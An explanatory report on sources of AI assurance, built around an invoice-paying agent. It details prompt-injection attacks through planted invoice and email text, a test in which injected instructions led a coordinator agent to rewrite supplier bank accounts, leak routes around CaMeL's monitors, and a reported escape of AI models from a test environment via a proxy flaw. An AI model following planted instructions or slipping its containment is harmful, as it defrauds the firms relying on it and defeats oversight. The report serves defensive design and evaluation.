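# Built-in constraints, certification and contracts as sources of AI assurance

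## What AI assurance is and three places it can come from

AI assurance is confidence that an AI system will behave acceptably, justified by reasons that people can state and examine. It matters to anyone who has to depend on a system without seeing inside it, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software or a firm letting a program pay its bills. A polished demonstration may make a buyer feel confident, but it gives assurance only to the extent that the buyer can explain why the system's performance that day bears on what it will do later. These reasons come from three main places: engineers may have built the system so that it cannot do certain things, an outside body may have examined it, or some party may have promised a certain behaviour and must answer for a breach.

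The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes, and software engineers have since given it a strict meaning. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for vocabulary, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has come true or will. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on how long it holds, under what conditions and with how much uncertainty. "The payment agent is safe" does not qualify. "Until 31 December the agent will send no money to an account outside the approved list, provided that only the finance department can edit the list" comes close, but strictly it should also include a figure for the uncertainty.

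According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the need for such grounds grows with dependence on the system and is greatest for systems that are complex, new or built on technology with a history of problems, such as software. However, the standard does not include vocabulary for services that someone operates and manages continuously. Many firms rent AI as a service of this kind, and the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, so a claim about the system at purchase may not describe the system in use.

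Some writers use "assurance" more narrowly. The UK government defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, and the six techniques it lists, from bias audits to formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement), are all forms of examination. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also use the word to mean an evaluation in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They distinguish it from an audit because it covers how people built the system as well as the result, continues throughout the system's life and aims more at improvement than at finding fault. On the wider definition, examination is one source of assurance among several, and a buyer can have good grounds for confidence before anyone evaluates the system.

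The relying party is the buyer, user, regulator or person affected by the system who acts on the assurance. The term comes from digital security. One definition listed by NIST, the US standards agency, is an entity that relies on a certificate and the authority that issued it. Under this definition, the relying party trusts both the certificate and its issuer, and either can be unreliable.

### An agent that pays invoices

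An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, picks a next step, receives the result, and repeats until the task is done. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "pay $2,000 to account 4471", which ordinary software around the model carries out. Engineers can therefore add a step that checks each request before it reaches the bank.

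Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads, which the agent may follow as if they came from its user. This can work because the model receives the user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice containing an instruction to pay a different account, written in white type on a white background. The agent would read this instruction even though a clerk would not see it.

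Suppose a firm pays a vendor $100,000 a year for an agent that pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $2,000 each. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The agent handles $20 million a year, 200 times the vendor's fee, and losing the payments for just 50 average invoices would cost as much as the vendor earns from the firm in a year. Both the firm and its suppliers are relying parties. The suppliers ship goods expecting the agent to pay them, but they have no contract with the vendor and cannot inspect the software.

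### Trusting a mechanism, an examiner or a promisor

Suppose the firm connects the agent to its bank through a payment service that checks every tool call against a list of approved supplier accounts and rejects any call naming another account. The agent cannot edit the list. This is a built-in constraint, a limit that the system's structure enforces outside the AI model, whatever the model decides. The white-type invoice may fool the model completely, but the payment service still won't send money to the fraudster's account. Here the relying party trusts a mechanism, which must cover every route to the bank (the job of what security engineers call a reference monitor), run code that works as its programmers intended, and use a correct list. The mechanism also prevents only what its rule forbids, so it would not stop the agent from paying a listed supplier twice or paying $20,000 when the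 firm owed $2,000.

Vendors often use the word "guardrails" both for constraints of this kind and for trained refusals. A trained refusal is a model's tendency, learned in training, to decline some requests. It makes bad behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. Whether it works on a particular invoice depends on the wording, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings, which would not help against the account list. Suppose, again for illustration, that training has brought the agent to ignore 99 planted instructions in every 100. A fraudster who sends 100 differently worded invoices then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts succeed or fail independently.

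A buyer who hears "guardrails" can ask what happens if the model issues the payment instruction anyway, which shows whether the guardrails are trained refusals or controls outside the model. Some products fall between the two. For example, a second model that screens incoming invoices for suspicious text is separate from the agent's model, but its screening also relies on learned tendencies, so for most purposes it belongs with the trained refusals.

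The firm may also hold an auditor's report. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. A certificate is a public statement by an outside body that a defined thing met a defined standard at a defined time. Suppose the auditor put 300 test invoices through the agent and found no wrong payments. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of error-free trials, which here gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. One per cent of the firm's invoices is 100 a year, or $200,000, so the firm could still lose twice the vendor's fee even though the test found no errors. The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble those the agent will meet, and fraudsters have good reason to send ones that differ. A firm that relies on the report is trusting the examiner's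 skill and honesty, and trusting that the vendor still runs the system the examiner saw.

How much an examiner's independence matters depends on the type of assurance. In a 2021 blog post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) distinguished compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which examines in an open-ended way how a system works and what harm it might do. CDEI held that compliance assurance needs independent third parties but risk assurance can be done without them. It said the main obstacle to compliance assurance for AI was a lack of commonly accepted standards for both the systems and the auditors' own work. Kim and colleagues note that an external auditor may lack access to critical data, while an internal one may have a conflict of interest.

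Finally, the vendor may have promised in its contract to compensate the firm for payments that the agent sends astray. The firm is then trusting the vendor to keep its promise. The promise doesn't block any payments or show how the agent works, but it shifts the loss to the vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to prevent it. This is only an indirect reason for confidence in the agent's behaviour. A vendor that expects to pay for errors will probably take more care, but a careless vendor with good insurance can sign the same clause. For the promise to protect the firm, the vendor must have the money, the wording must cover the loss, and the firm must be able to obtain a remedy, such as damages or a court order. The agent handles $20 million a year and the vendor receives $100,000 in fees, so the firm should not assume that the vendor will promise unlimited compensation.

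### Earlier forms of the comparison

Legal scholars were comparing built-in limits with enforceable rules long before firms had AI agents. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) identified four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the physical world as people find it, including what other people have made. He argued that code is the internet's equivalent of architecture. A site that demands a password regulates its visitors much as a locked door does. Law threatens punishment after an act, whereas architecture, such as the brick wall in Lessig's example, constrains people as they act. The account list works like architecture, and the vendor's promise works like law.

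Lessig also showed how one kind of regulation can work through another. A government that wants people to smoke less can ban smoking, tax it, advertise against it or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. In the last case, the law works by changing the product's architecture. The firm could similarly use its contract to require the account list. It would then have a mechanism to stop the payment, and if that mechanism turned out to be missing, it could pursue whoever had promised it.

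Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, warned that people who think of regulation as something governments do fail to see that code also regulates them. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, went further and denied that software is a kind of architecture. It prevents forbidden behaviour on the spot, as a wall does, but programmers can reshape it almost at will, which makes it more like law. One weakness he identified is that the people whom software governs may have no reasonable way to find out what it permits. Another is that software is prone to sudden failure, because hackers can exploit its flexibility and because automatic operation hides unintended results from people. A faulty account check, unlike a crumbling wall, can pass bad payments with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

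Engineers have made a similar distinction for personal data. *Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) contrasts privacy-by-policy, in which an organisation tells people about its data practices and offers them choices, with privacy-by-architecture. The second approach collects as little identifiable data as possible and favours anonymity and storage on the user's own device, so that a company cannot leak a home address, for example, because it never received one. Cranor's lecture slides on that work, *Privacy engineering, privacy by design, privacy impact assessments, and privacy governance* (2013), compare the weaknesses of the two approaches. Policy needs enforcement, and bad actors, mistakes or government mandates can still lead to violations. Architecture requires less trust and fails only if the technology breaks down or new data or technology defeats it, but people often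 regard it as too expensive or restrictive. It also does not always make violations impossible, since some of the systems that Cranor counts as architecture merely keep records that nobody could link to a person "with reasonable effort".

Neither comparison has a separate place for the examiner. *Designing for Privacy* (Kafura, 2009), a set of course slides on the same distinction, puts auditing under policy, as a way to reveal breaches that then lead to sanctions. For AI, auditing is worth separating from sanctions because either can exist without the other. A vendor can promise full compensation for an agent that no outsider has tested, or promise nothing for one that an auditor has reported on accurately.

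### Two yardsticks

Grimmelmann complains that software fails suddenly and that people cannot see what it does. Both complaints also apply to auditors and to people who make promises. They suggest judging any source of assurance by how gracefully it fails and how far anyone can verify it. A safeguard fails gracefully when the first loss is small, someone notices soon, the trouble does not spread, and people can undo the damage. The invoice figures give a rough estimate of each of these.

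- Size of the first loss: one average payment to the wrong account costs the firm $2,000. A fault that lets the agent empty the firm's bank account in a single transfer costs whatever was in it.
- Detection lag, the time between the first failure of a safeguard and someone recognising it: if 1 per cent of payments go astray, the firm loses about $4,000 in each of fifty working weeks. Noticing after a week limits the loss to $4,000, and noticing after a year makes it $200,000.
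- Spread: a wrong entry in the firm's own account list hurts that firm and perhaps one supplier. A flaw in the vendor's software can reach all the vendor's customers at once.
- Recoverability: a bank may be able to recall a payment if the firm rings the same afternoon. Once a fraudster has moved the money on through several other accounts, the firm will probably not see it again.

A safeguard can do well on one of these and badly on another. A mistaken payment of $20,000 that the bank reverses within hours harms the firm less than the 1 per cent leak, even though the leak's first loss is only a tenth as large.

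Verifiability is about who can check a safeguard, what they can check and how much effort or money it takes. An employee of the firm can confirm in a few minutes that one route is closed by ordering a one-dollar payment to an unlisted account and watching the payment service reject it. Showing that no other route exists takes access to the code and someone able to read it. A supplier waiting for its money can make neither check. Anyone with a copy of the auditor's report can read the conclusions, but confirming them means paying for much of the work again. The two parties who signed the contract can easily read it, but the firm may not be able to see enough of the vendor's finances to know whether the vendor could pay. The firm also may not find out whether a court would read the compensation clause as it does until there is a loss to argue about.

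## How a built-in constraint is enforced

The payment service in the invoice example is a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. When the model writes a tool call, the monitor checks whether the account number is on the approved list. If it is, the monitor passes the instruction to the bank and returns the bank's confirmation to the agent. If it isn't, the monitor sends nothing to the bank and returns an error message to the agent.

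This works only if the monitor holds the bank password and the agent does not. An agent with the password could send requests to the bank without going through the monitor. The monitor must also send the bank the same request that it checked. If it fetched a new copy from the agent after the check, the account number could have changed.

### What makes a monitor trustworthy

The idea of the reference monitor comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could run any program on the machine. A fraudster who has taken over an agent through prompt injection is in much the same position. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

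- It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter the checks can remove them.
- The system must always invoke it. If some program skips the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system was then in effect the monitor, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. A firm paying invoices makes the same mistake if its payment service accepts anything from the accounting package without checking it, because the whole package then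 becomes part of the monitor.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, several of which explain why these requirements matter. They argued for small, simple designs because faults in protection code don't show up in normal use. Ordinary users rarely attempt forbidden actions, so someone has to find the faults by reading the code line by line.

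They also held that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Suppose the firm leaves a genuine supplier off its list of approved accounts. The payment fails, the supplier complains, and the firm corrects the list within days. If the firm instead kept a list of known fraudsters and left one off, the payment would go through and nobody would notice, possibly for a very long time.

Another of their principles is that every access needs a check, so relying on stored results is risky. If the payment service copies the approved list each morning and the finance department removes an account from the list at noon, the agent can keep paying that account until the next day. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs, and requiring two separate keys for sensitive actions.

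### Access capabilities and the seL4 team

An access capability limits which tools an agent can reach, whereas a check on account numbers limits only what it can do with one tool. The capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use one object in stated ways, and the term is unrelated to an AI model's abilities. A program without a token for the bank cannot contact the bank, whatever name it gives or password it guesses.

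Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, used these tokens to build a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and mathematical proofs show that, under stated conditions, it enforces the limits its tokens express. Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment. The email agent reads the inbox, the invoice agent compares invoices with the firm's orders and receipts, the approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them. The fifth agent, a coordinator, takes requests from the user, divides up the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

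When the payment agent's model generates a payment request, the agent's program presents its token for the bank's "pay" function. The kernel confirms that the agent's compartment holds the token, then passes the call to the bank program with a badge. The badge is a number that identifies the caller and that the caller cannot alter. The bank program can therefore record which agent made the request, even if a hijacked agent identifies itself as another. If an agent has no token for a function, the kernel refuses the call.

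The email agent can use only the inbox, so it cannot pay anyone even if a malicious email prompts it to. Alhindi also gave each bank function its own token, so the approval agent cannot pay, the payment agent cannot approve, and no single agent can complete a payment. Two agents pass work through an area of memory that only they share, and the kernel stops any agent that writes where it has no permission.

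A token determines which functions an agent may call, but not whether a particular call is right. The approval agent can still approve a false invoice. A token for the "pay" function doesn't restrict who receives the money, so the firm would still need the account list.

### Checking the whole team

Even when each agent can do very little, the agents pass text to each other, and that text may contain an attacker's instructions. The kernel doesn't read these messages, so it won't stop the email agent from passing a planted instruction to the invoice agent over a connection that the designer gave it.

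Alhindi tested for this danger with a rule of thumb from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it out. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. Meta also warns that people may approve such requests blindly, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

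Alhindi labelled the tool functions U if they return text an outsider could have written, P if they reveal the firm's private data, and C if they alter something or send it outside the system. Each of the five agents satisfies the rule when examined alone, but four violate it when examined as part of the team.

| Agent | What it can reach | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | U: inbox | keeps the rule | keeps the rule |
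| Invoice | P: firm's records; C: ledger | keeps the rule | breaks the rule |
| Coordinator | P: bank status; C: payee list, ledger, stopping agents | keeps the rule | breaks the rule |
| Approval | P: firm's records; C: approving payments, ledger | keeps the rule | breaks the rule |
| Payment | P: bank status; C: making payments, ledger | keeps the rule | breaks the rule |

To find this, Alhindi's program draws a graph with an arrow from agent x to agent y wherever x can pass text to y. This happens if x writes to memory that y reads, or if x writes to a tool that y reads from. Starting from the agents that read untrusted input, the program follows the arrows and collects every agent that the input could reach, a set called R(U). It does the same from the agents that read private data to get R(P). With F(a) for the set of functions that agent a can call, the team breaks the rule if

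∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) contains a function labelled C.

At least one agent can receive both untrusted text and private data and can also change something. Here, text from a supplier's email goes from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read.

The program takes the arrows in its graph from the files that fix every permission before the system starts. The kernel enforces the permissions in those same files, so the graph includes every connection the agents have. This works only for a team whose membership and permissions don't change while it runs. If agents could create new agents, the program would have to repeat the analysis as the team changed.

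Alhindi then attacked the running team. An email from a supplier's usual address carried a genuine invoice, a notice of a new bank account and an instruction for any AI assistant to update the account before approving the invoice. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the supplier's account in the bank's list. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money in any run because each approval had used the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the account now on the list. An approved-accounts check would not have stopped that payment. Such a check depends on the agent being unable to edit the list, as was the case in the previous section's example.

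The repair replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no AI model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. The repaired team follows the rule, and in another 40 runs the note never reached any agent and no account changed. Those runs alone are weak evidence, because by the rule of thumb from the previous section they only exclude a failure rate above about 7 per cent. The better reason for confidence is that the note has no route through the repaired team. The drawback is that a supplier who really has changed banks must now tell the firm some other way.

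The check identifies agents that an attacker might be able to steer, but it can't measure how often attacks succeed. It also flagged the payment agent, which never paid the attacker in these runs. The 7 in 40 figure applies to one email and one model, GPT-4o mini, and a different model could follow the note more or less often.

### Labels on data and two separate models

Alhindi's repair works because the firm needs only a few fixed fields from each invoice. Sometimes a model has to read free text, such as a supplier's written description of its charges. One solution is to give the reading to a model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined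 model without tools reads that text. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines this split with information-flow control, which means labelling data by its origin and restricting where data with each label may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. If a user asks it to pay the latest invoice from a paper supplier, it would go through these steps:

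1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values. A planted instruction may trick it into returning the fraudster's account number, but cannot add a step to the program.
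4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter runs a policy function that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. A policy might deny any payment to an account number that came from an email.

CaMeL's labels, called "capabilities", record where data came from and who may read it. They are not tokens that give a program access to a tool.

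The labels are necessary because the split protects only the sequence of steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the user's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, which the plan has already fixed, but it can change the email's content. Similarly, a malicious invoice could change the account number or the amount without changing the plan. The policy in step 5 requires the privileged model to write a plan that takes the account number from the firm's own supplier records. If the policy also rejects amounts that came from emails, the plan must take the amount from the purchase order.

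Labels are useful only if they follow the data through every calculation. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a value can carry the label U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither, and anything computed from several values carries all their labels. If the agent adds a delivery charge from an untrusted email to a price from the firm's records, the total is also untrusted.

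A label check gives finer control than closing off a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. A sandbox that permits outgoing email also permits an email full of stolen data, whereas a label check can block that email and let others through.

CaMeL works less well when untrusted text is supposed to decide what happens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the user's calendar if the sender asks for one. In such cases CaMeL asks the user for approval. An attacker can try to deceive the user instead, and users who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

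### A fallback that engineers have verified

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A late invoice causes little harm, but an aircraft still needs someone or something to fly it after a monitor rejects the autopilot's command. Control engineers handle such cases with runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler verified controller, and a switch for changing between them.

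The engineers first work out a set R of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. For an aircraft, a state would include its height, speed and angle. At each check, the switch calculates every state that the advanced controller's next command could lead to before the following check. If x is the present state, u the command and Δ the time between checks, the switch allows the command only if

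Reach(x, u, Δ) ⊆ R.

Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it may hand control back once the danger has passed. The safety argument is that the system starts inside R, the switch allows only commands that keep it inside R until the next check, and the simple controller can keep it safe from anywhere in R. This argument requires an accurate model of how the aircraft responds, but it doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller could be a neural network that no one understands. If R is calculated cautiously, the switch will interrupt the advanced controller more often than it needs to.

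The firm could build something similar with a clerk's queue as the fallback. At the volume given earlier, the agent pays about $80,000 on each of 250 working days. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose the firm requires a person's approval for any payment that would take the day's total past $150,000. If the monitor checks each payment before it goes out, the agent can continue until the next payment would exceed that limit. If the monitor only reads the total once an hour, and the agent can send up to $40,000 in that time, the clerk has to take over once the total passes $110,000.

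The cap limits a day's losses, but it doesn't make any single payment correct. Engineers can calculate R from an aircraft's laws of motion, but there is no comparable way to calculate which invoices are genuine.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a reference monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching the steps of a single run of a program and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Safety properties are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and which nothing afterwards can undo.

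Let Γ be the set of permitted runs, σ a run outside Γ, and σ[..i] the first i steps of σ. Γ is a safety property if, for every such σ, there is some i for which every run that begins with σ[..i] is outside Γ. "Never pay an unlisted account" meets this condition. A run breaks the rule at the step where it pays an unlisted account, and no later step can remove that payment from the run. The monitor reads the account number just before that step and can block the payment.

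Rules of this kind can also depend on what happened earlier. Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids sending messages once the program has read a file. It needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it rejects any message in the second. The firm could use the same method to stop the agent from paying the same invoice number twice. Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so the firm can build its policy from simple monitors.

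"Every approved invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because however late a payment is, the agent could still make it tomorrow. Adding a 30-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, because there is then a definite moment at which it is broken. A monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot enforce the deadline, since stopping the agent on day 30 doesn't pay the supplier. Schneider showed that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but this example shows that the monitor cannot enforce every safety property.

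Information flow falls outside the limit for a different reason. Whether a program has revealed a secret depends on what it would have done with a different secret, and a monitor observes only one run. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL. In simplified form, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the customer's balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes the variable. CaMeL therefore never labels the variable as secret, and the email reveals to its recipient that the balance is high. A monitor can prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, but it will also block some harmless runs. Garby and colleagues instead designed a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and produced a machine-checked proof that secret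 inputs cannot affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes.

Software that reads a program before it runs is not subject to Schneider's limit, because it can consider all the paths that the program might take. CaMeLoT, the extension to CaMeL that Nikolaou and colleagues built, does this with the privileged model's plan. One of its rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

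where AG means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT can also require that the plan always finishes, or that an approval step comes before a risky action. If a plan fails, the software shows the privileged model a path that breaks the rule so that it can write a better one. To keep the analysis manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe.

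Neither approach can enforce "pay only what is truly owed". An agent could read identical invoices, find identical records and send identical payments in two runs, even though the supplier delivered the paper in the first and sent empty boxes that a warehouse worker signed for in the second. The payment is owed only in the first run, but the monitor observes the same steps in both, so it must allow both payments or block both. The firm can at best replace the rule with one about records, such as "pay only if the invoice matches an order and a signed delivery note, and no one has paid it before". A monitor can enforce this rule, but it may still allow or block the wrong payments if the records are wrong.

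### What the designer must still supply

The designer must first supply a policy that expresses what the firm wants. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how a restriction can disappear as it passes from one component to the next. An instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail server then checks only that the credential is valid. No component checks that the mail goes to Alice. Wei and Xiong also note that limits on individual agents don't limit the task as a whole, since two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that after a delay an agent may retry an operation because it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. It could then pay an invoice twice, unless the policy covers retries.

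The trust labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues, whose firm builds security tools for agents, call label assignment the approach's trusted base and say that every system they surveyed specifies it too loosely. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, which is wrong if the user has pasted in text from a fraudster's email. FIDES, another label-based system, treats unlabelled data as trusted, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Alhindi's team check has the same weakness. It treats the firm's records as private but not as untrusted, so if those records included comments typed by suppliers, the repaired team could pass the check and still be open to attack.

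Finally, the components that enforce the policy have to work. In Alhindi's system, these include the kernel, the tool programs, the device drivers, the supervisor that can stop an agent, the software that turns the policy file into permissions, and a relay outside seL4 that carries messages to and from the AI model. In CaMeL, they include the interpreter. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, features the interpreter inherits from Python, such as error handling, make its behaviour hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues found a second leak just outside the interpreter, in a loop that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and because nothing tracks or limits the reruns, an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Alhindi cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment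 through a flaw in a proxy, the software meant to be their only connection to the outside.

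## What built-in constraints have achieved in software and AI agents

Database programmers dealt with a problem similar to prompt injection long before AI agents existed. A website that looks up a customer's orders sends its database a command written in SQL. Many early sites built this command by pasting in the visitor's text, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change what the command did. Attackers used this technique, called SQL injection, to read or delete data without authorization.

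Parameterised queries removed the cause of SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank where, for example, the customer's name belongs. The database settles the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won", since better recognition of malicious queries had not solved the problem. Parameterised queries protect only the programs that use them, and a site that still pastes text into its commands remains vulnerable.

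It also depends on SQL's grammar, which lets the database tell a command from a name. English has no such grammar, and no one has built a blank whose contents a model will reliably treat as data only. The constraints in the previous section therefore act on the agent's tool calls and data instead.

### Memory flaws in Android

Google's Android operating system provides the best data on the effects of ruling out a type of fault. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory outside the area meant for them, and attackers can use these memory-safety flaws to take over a device. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most programs that could make these errors. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code in place.

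Memory-safety flaws made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the 2025 share below 20 per cent. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024 (Dark Reading, *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*, 2024), so the falling share was not just a result of other flaws becoming more common.

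Rust may not explain the whole fall in flaws. Old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, and Google models the density of flaws after t years as proportional to e^(−t/λ), where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. If λ is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e², or about 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. Much of the fall therefore came from C and C++ code growing older. But that code was also ageing before 2019, and the number of flaws stayed high because programmers kept adding new unsafe code. Google also hardened its existing C and C++ during these years, and thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. There was no version of Android without Rust to compare these results with.

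Vander Stoep compares the languages more directly. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines, while its C and C++ code historically had roughly 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust contained four more undiscovered flaws, the density would be one per million lines, about a thousandth of the C and C++ figure.

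The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4 per cent of the code in which programmers may do things that the compiler cannot check. Engineers caught it before release. It would also have been unexploitable because of Android's memory allocator, which surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages that crash a program as soon as it touches them. The crash made otherwise silent damage visible, but the crash reports didn't clearly identify the cause, which delayed the repair.

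Rust did not slow the programmers down, either. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw about a quarter as many medium and large changes. But a memory-safe language does not prevent most other mistakes. According to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), the worst of the vulnerabilities fixed that month let an attacker run code on a device without its user doing anything.

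### Taking away the functions a task doesn't need

For AI agents, most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. An agent works in a simulated bank, chat service, travel agency or office, and some of the data its tools return contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark's software records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

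The attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed both matter when judging an agent's security. In the original 2024 tests, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7 per cent of the time and against Claude 3 Opus 11.3 per cent of the time. Command-R+ had the lowest rate, about 1 per cent, but it completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so it was probably too weak to carry out the attacks.

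Alhindi tested seL4, the microkernel behind the invoice team in the previous section, on the banking and chat parts of AgentDojo. The agent, GPT-4o mini, ran in an isolated compartment that held tokens either for every function or only for those the user's task required. The model saw descriptions of all the functions in both configurations, so only its permissions differed. Across 249 attack cases, each run three times, attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of runs with all the tokens and 7 per cent with the limited set. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the model made to functions it had no token for.

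Some of that drop was due to chance. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every token available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call. Another 90 failed in the limited configuration even though the kernel had not refused any call they needed, for example because the model happened not to follow the instruction on that run.

Alhindi removed this element of chance by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With all the tokens, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the limited set, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73 per cent) and let 67 through (27 per cent). The 27 per cent is a better guide than the 7 per cent to what the permissions guarantee, because it doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled.

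Every attack that succeeded under the limited permissions used only functions that the user's own task needed. About half of those that worked on the model used the payment function, with the attacker as recipient. The 73 per cent is an average over AgentDojo's attackers, who have various goals, many of which need an extra function. A fraudster who only wants money would use the payment function, which the agent in the invoice example needs all day, so limiting the agent's other functions would not hinder the fraud.

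The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A firm has to grant permissions before it knows exactly what each day's work will require, and would probably grant more.

### Checking the details of each call

A monitor that also checks the recipient and the amount can stop some of the payments that seL4's tokens let through. *Progent* (2025) describes such a monitor. A rule might allow payments only to recipients on a list, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

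Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. If the agent later finds something that seems to require different rules, the model drafts a revision. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions, then checks whether the revision would permit any call that the current rules forbid. Revisions that only tighten the rules take effect at once, and any others need approval.

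With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The test automatically approved every change that loosened Progent's rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of revisions needed that person's decision. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks in a rerun of Progent with hand-written rules.

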